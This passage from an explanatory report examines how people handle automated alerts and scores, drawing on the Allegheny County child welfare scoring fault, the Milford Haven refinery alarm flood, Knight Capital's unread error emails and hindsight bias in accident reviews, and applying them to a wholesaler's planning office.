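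A better detector would not necessarily remove these alerts, because the software lacks information about the organisation. The same is true of the wholesaler's festival beer order, where recording the festival in a shared calendar might prevent more unnecessary alerts than retraining the model. If planners mark such alerts only as "false", the company can't tell them apart from alerts caused by data errors.

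The interviews show how analysts explain their work, not how often each cause occurs or how many attacks they miss.

### Wrong scores in child welfare

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take calls about possible child abuse or neglect decide which reports to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest-risk cases, the screen labels an investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to decide against one.

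The software showed some wrong scores because a technical fault made database queries return zeros for information that existed, such as a family's earlier contact with services. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, 2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

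Staff used the scores without following them blindly. They chose to investigate 66% of all cases marked mandatory, but only 57% of those wrongly marked mandatory. They were also good at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they selected almost 60% of the cases whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. After investigating, visiting social workers opened a case for more than half of the underestimated group and 15% of the others.

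The staff did less well with scores that were too high. Except among the highest scores, they treated these cases much like those with correct scores, and they still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly marked mandatory. Some of these investigations may have been justified, because "wrong" means only that the displayed score differed from the one the model should have given. Most of the errors were also small.

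Staff could hear the call and look up the original records, which the fault had not changed. They had also done the job without a score before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues think both helped staff notice errors, but they could not vary either one to test this. It is unclear whether staff who had always worked with the score would notice as many.

Planners might catch wrong scores under the same conditions. For example, if a broken feed reports zero stock to the model but the planner can see 200 crates in the warehouse system, the error is easy to find.

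### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. The Health and Safety Executive (1997), Britain's workplace-safety regulator, published its investigation as *The Explosion and Fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*.

A thunderstorm had disrupted the plant about five hours earlier. During the recovery, a valve stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Operators kept pumping liquid into a vessel whose normal outlet was closed. The liquid overflowed into the system that burns off waste gas, filled a drum there and broke a pipe. About 20 tonnes of flammable material escaped and caught fire.

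The refinery's alarms included one for the high level in the drum, but the operators did not act on it. In the last 11 minutes, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 125 per operator every ten minutes, and a rate above ten counts as a flood. Too many of the alarms had high priority, and no screen gave an overview of the process that would have shown more liquid entering than leaving. The operators dealt with individual symptoms and did not find the cause.

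In this case, the warning reached the right people, but they could not pick it out. The valve display also gave them false information. A planning office could have the same problem, though more slowly, if a closed port set off 300 late-order alerts. A total showing goods leaving the warehouse faster than they arrived might reveal the cause sooner than any single alert.

### Knight Capital's unread emails

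Knight Capital, a US stockbroking firm, lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm (2013), a technician had installed new trading software on seven of eight servers but missed the last. A new instruction then activated an old function on that server, which kept sending orders even after customers' orders had been filled. The server produced more than 4 million trades from 212 small orders.

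The first warning came at 8:01 a.m., when an internal system began sending automatic emails that named the order router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Power Peg was the old function. A group of staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

After trading began, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. Another tool showed the firm's growing financial position, but it sent no alerts, so someone had to watch it.

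Unlike the operators at Milford Haven, Knight's staff had time to investigate. The 97 emails arrived at about one a minute, and reading one might have prompted an inquiry. But nobody was assigned to read them, there was no deadline for responding, and no message went to a manager when the first went unanswered. A planning company may have the same weakness if its software sends failed-order messages to a shared mailbox. It should name one person to answer each type of message and test the process by triggering a harmless fault.

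### Hindsight and missing successes

Both warnings look obvious now because we know which warnings mattered. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning that it happened. In *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight*, Fischhoff (1975) gave people accounts of little-known historical events. Those who were told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when asked to ignore what they had been told.

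An investigator who searches Knight's mail for "Power Peg" finds 97 relevant messages. To judge the staff fairly, the investigator also needs to know how many similar emails arrived on ordinary mornings. If 100 arrived on each of 250 mornings a year, staff would have received 25,000 a year, almost all of them harmless. That would make their neglect easier to understand, though the firm would still be responsible for sending important error messages through a channel nobody read.

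Accident files are also a biased sample, because a warning that someone acts on in time usually leaves no accident to investigate. Suppose the wholesaler's planners receive 1,000 correct warnings of serious shortages in a year and act in time on 980. The other 20 end in empty shelves. A manager who reviews only those 20 will find an ignored warning in every file and may conclude that planners ignore warnings, although they acted in time on 98% of them. The files also leave out the false alarms that planners rightly dismissed.

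To avoid this, the manager could mix the 20 failures with alerts of the same type that ended well. A reviewer then decides which alerts needed action, using only the information available at the time. If the reviewer also dismisses most of the 20, the company needs to give planners better evidence. If the reviewer spots them easily, the company should look at workload, training and who was responsible for answering.
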